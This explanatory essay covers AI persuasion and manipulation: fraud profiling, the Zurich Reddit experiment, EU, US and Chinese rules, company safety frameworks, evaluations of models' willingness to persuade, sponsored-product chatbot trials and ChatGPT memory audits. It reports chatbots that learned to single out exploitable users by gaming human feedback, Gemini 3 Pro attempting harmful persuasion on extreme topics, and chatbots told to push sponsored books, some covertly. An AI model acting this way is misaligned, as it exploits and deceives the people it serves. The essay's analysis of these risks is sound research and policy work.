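Banks need some idea of who is at risk of fraud to give those people extra protection. Suppose 2% of all customers fall for a scam each year, but 3% of those who score in the top quarter on a susceptibility scale do. A bank that warns only that quarter would reach 37.5% of future victims. A fraudster with the same list could call only those customers and raise the success rate of the calls by half.

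The fraudster also has less reason than the bank to care about errors. The bank bothers 97 people who were safe for every three who weren't, while the fraudster loses almost nothing from a failed call. In this example, the bank might do better to delay unusual payments for everyone, which doesn't require profiling anyone's character.

Measurement has other protective uses. Regulators need experiments to find out whether a technique impairs people's decisions, and teachers need them to find out whether a tutorial makes people more resistant. Publication can help manipulators, but how much depends on what researchers publish. The finding that AI more easily persuades people who trust it helps manipulators a little. A file of named people's scores, or a tested program for producing them, would help far more. Withholding measures also does little to stop a persuader that can experiment. The chatbots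 trained by Williams and colleagues identified which simulated users they could exploit, and they did so without a published scale.

### The Zurich experiment

University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. In one version of the experiment, a second language model read each target's posting history and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could suit them. None of the targets had agreed to take part, but the researchers told the model that users had given informed consent.

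The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that society needed to know what malicious users could already do. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested arguments on posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users.

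The researchers' defence is partly sound, because ratings of arguments, which OpenAI's test relied on, don't show whether anyone in a real discussion changed their mind. But that is a better reason to study persuasion in the field than to profile strangers or pose as a rape victim. The profiling seems to have added very little. In the team's draft results, personalised comments changed people's minds about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%. Such profiles can also be wrong about people.

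The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

### What regulators found about Cambridge Analytica

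Cambridge Analytica is the usual example of personality profiling in politics, but its claims went well beyond what regulators established. The firm obtained data from a Facebook personality quiz that also collected data about users' friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived people who took the quiz by telling them it wouldn't collect their names. Britain's data protection regulator fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect users' data.

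The firm's chief executive said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. When the British regulator closed its investigation in 2020, it reported that the firm had mostly used common methods, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it hadn't used to train the models. Neither regulator established that the profiles changed anyone's vote. The offence was in how the firm got the data, and didn't depend on whether the profiles worked.

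### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 without relaxing the existing bans. It added two more, concerning intimate images and child abuse material, which have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

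Suppose a companion chatbot infers from a woman's messages that she is lonely, waits until late at night and offers her a €40 upgrade. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, Article 5(1)(a) bans this only if four conditions hold: a company supplies or uses an AI system, the system uses one of the banned techniques, the technique materially distorts behaviour, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

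The first condition clearly holds. The second probably does too, because the guidelines give a very similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

The third condition is that the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision and led her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. As with persuadability, nobody can observe this for one person. Suppose the company's own test shows that 4% of users buy the upgrade when the offer comes at a random hour, and 6% buy it when they seem lonely. If the timing deters nobody, a third of the buyers in the second group bought because of it, but no buyer can prove that she is one of them. A regulator doesn't need that proof, since a plausible causal link and a likely effect are enough under the guidelines. The company's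 test would be good evidence that the timing worked, but the regulator would still have to argue that the timing impaired people's judgement.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Losing €40 is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if a million people bought the upgrade and the company collected €40 million. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they require that the effects on individuals always be "material and significant". The case would be stronger if the chatbot had made her emotionally dependent or led her into serious debt.

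Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover her case, because the European Commission says that loneliness can affect anyone and isn't a specific social or economic situation. If the company had targeted her because she was elderly and had reduced mental capacity, (b) could apply. Nobody would then have to show that the pitch had impaired an informed decision, but the harm would still have to be significant.

The harm condition also means the law permits some manipulation for good ends. The guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. Under the hidden-influence account, this would be objectionable unless the user had agreed to it.

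The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines state that a system can learn to manipulate people by gaming human feedback, as chatbots did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. But they exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company that never looks for such behaviour might call it incidental, so the strength of the ban depends partly on what regulators expect companies to test for.

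Consumer law may be more useful to the woman with the €40 upgrade. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and it doesn't require significant harm. For practices aimed at a vulnerable group, the standard is an average member of that group. The directive wouldn't cover a chatbot that used the same timing to recruit her to a political cause.

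### Data protection and political advertising

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies before anyone tries to persuade her. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests, behaviour or health, and the loneliness score fits that definition well. The company must have a legal basis for the profile and tell her about it. If she objects to its use for direct marketing, the company must stop using it for that purpose, whether or not the pitch has harmed her.

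EU law sets stricter rules for special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity and political opinions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can fall into these categories even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly. A record that someone is lonely may not count as health data, but a record that they are probably depressed almost certainly would. A company would generally need the person's explicit consent to use that second record for marketing.

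Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Targeted adverts usually don't have such effects, but European data protection authorities have said they might if they exploit a known vulnerability, for example by promoting gambling to someone in financial difficulty. The bank's fraud score is profiling as well. The GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but automatically freezing someone's account because of the score could fall under Article 22.

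These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know about the profile. A chatbot might also have learned to react to signs of loneliness without ever storing a score. That is still processing of personal data, but a user who asked for a copy of her records would find no entry labelled "lonely". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that following the GDPR can also help a company under the AI Act.

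Political advertisers face more specific rules under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025. They may use personal data to target online political adverts only if they collected the data from the person and got explicit, separate consent for that use. They may not profile people using special categories of data, even with consent. A party therefore couldn't buy the chatbot company's loneliness scores and use them to choose who sees its adverts.

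This rule is much easier to apply than the ban in the AI Act because no one has to prove that such an advert manipulated or harmed anybody. Its main gap is that it covers only advertising. If a chatbot favours a party when a user asks about an election, and nobody paid or arranged for it to do so, the answer probably isn't a political advert. Campaigns can still test several messages on volunteers and show everyone the most persuasive one. Since tailoring messages to individuals often adds little, the rule may not make campaigns much less persuasive. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU, and both blamed the regulation.

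### Rules outside the EU

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. Under its long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the €40 upgrade might be easier to challenge in the US than under the AI Act, at least on the question of harm. But the First Amendment strongly protects political persuasion, and federal law has no equivalent of the EU's limits on targeting.

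State laws are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that pose as human to sell people something or influence their vote. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Neither law would stop a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI from selling upgrades to lonely people.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. They also ban algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and this ban fits the lonely customer's case more closely than the AI Act does.

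### What companies promise and what their models refuse

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks that their safety frameworks track. OpenAI listed it as one of four such risks in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision, leaving it to usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm at scale. Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but said that the capability wasn't well enough understood to include in its commitments.

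Rules for models' everyday behaviour are broader. The February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec lets models write political arguments for a broad audience, but not arguments crafted to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models directs them not to manipulate people, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is close to the hidden-influence account. The seller who openly admits to targeting lonely people would pass that check, though the constitution also rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses.

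In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful persuasion in practice. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, they ask a model to argue for each of 600 claims, from harmless opinions to incitement to mass murder, in conversation with a simulated user. Another model then judges whether it tried. Simulating the user avoids putting people at risk, and judging whether the model tried catches attempts that would have failed on this user but might work on someone else. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 84% of a deliberately difficult sample.

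GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one.

Later models from two of the companies did much better. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on these topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The instructions described the exercise as a research study, which might have made a model more willing. When that description was removed, along with a line urging the model to try its hardest, Gemini's rate was still 75%.

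Google, which had added manipulation to its safety framework, thus had the most compliant model of the three. This doesn't necessarily breach the framework, because its threshold concerns how effective a model is at manipulation as well as whether it will try. Google's report found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled, and that the test was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

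A model's refusal to promote murder is also weak evidence of how it will behave when working for a shop. Researchers told five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to steer shoppers towards sponsored products, and found no significant differences in how often the models succeeded.

### Does a "Sponsored" label protect people?

That experiment is the best test so far of whether disclosure works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so by chance a fifth of the chosen books would be sponsored. Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead.

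| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books high up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for them more than doubled the share of people who chose one. That share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, which could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 12, so they may help somewhat. Even a 12-point fall would leave the share far above what it was when the chatbot only showed sponsored books first.

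Some people who chose a sponsored book despite its label had apparently not taken the label in, or hadn't understood that the chatbot's reasons were part of the advertising. Salvi and colleagues later told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly 35% had kept their book at first, so about one in seven of those people changed their mind. The fall was as large among people who had seen the labels. Others who chose a labelled book may simply have liked it. People who had seen the labels initially kept their books about as often as people in the other groups, and because the sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no worse on average.

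A label therefore gives people information, but it doesn't undo the persuasion. It is also unclear whether the AI Act would prohibit even the hidden version, because ending up with a different free book is unlikely to count as a significant harm. EU consumer law does require traders to disclose paid promotion, which is roughly what the labels did. Article 50 of the AI Act requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, as everyone who used the chatbot in this experiment presumably did. The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on that article on 20 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

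A stronger rule would limit what a company can tell a chatbot to do. It could let the chatbot display sponsored products but not argue for them, since display alone had little effect. Or it could require the chatbot to show the best unsponsored alternative next to each sponsored product, which researchers could test with the same experimental design.

### Did anyone agree to be remembered?

A chatbot that remembers its users can learn their weaknesses without a questionnaire. ChatGPT's memory feature stores short notes about a person and uses them in later conversations. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 of these notes from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched the message before each note for a command such as "remember this" and found one for fewer than 5% of the notes, so ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked.

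In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found almost the same share, 96%, among 2,050 notes from a mostly European and American group. They classed 52% of the notes as containing psychological information and 7% as containing special categories of data under the GDPR. One of their examples describes a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. Such a note could help a chatbot give considerate advice, but it could also help someone selling a career course exploit that fear. Neither study found ChatGPT exploiting the notes in this way.

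The health figures in the newer audit are inconsistent. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the notes contained health disclosures, but their classifier also gave 82% of all notes a score meant only for text with no personal health data. By that score, at most 18% contained any. Much of the difference probably comes from notes about age or occupation, which the classifier often labelled as health-related background.

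A user may have given ChatGPT permission to save a note without asking it to save that one. OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and that users could delete notes or switch the feature off. The GDPR doesn't require consent for every use of ordinary personal data. But where a company does rely on consent, it must be specific and informed, and for health data it must usually also be explicit. Leaving a general setting switched on is weak evidence that someone agreed to a lasting record of their addiction treatment. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory didn't always appear.

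Letting a chatbot remember personal information also doesn't mean agreeing to be persuaded with it. Someone may want a chatbot to remember their fear of failure so it can encourage them, but not want an advertiser to use it. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. Users or regulators can enforce this only if they can see what the company has stored and how it uses it.

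It has become harder to see what ChatGPT has stored about its users. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of saved notes with a summary as the default, so users no longer see the individual notes unless they return to the old setting. Zaman and Hoque found that files downloaded from ChatGPT no longer seem to include the notes either, so other researchers may be unable to repeat their audit on newer data. People in the EU can still ask OpenAI for the personal data it holds about them, including what it has inferred.
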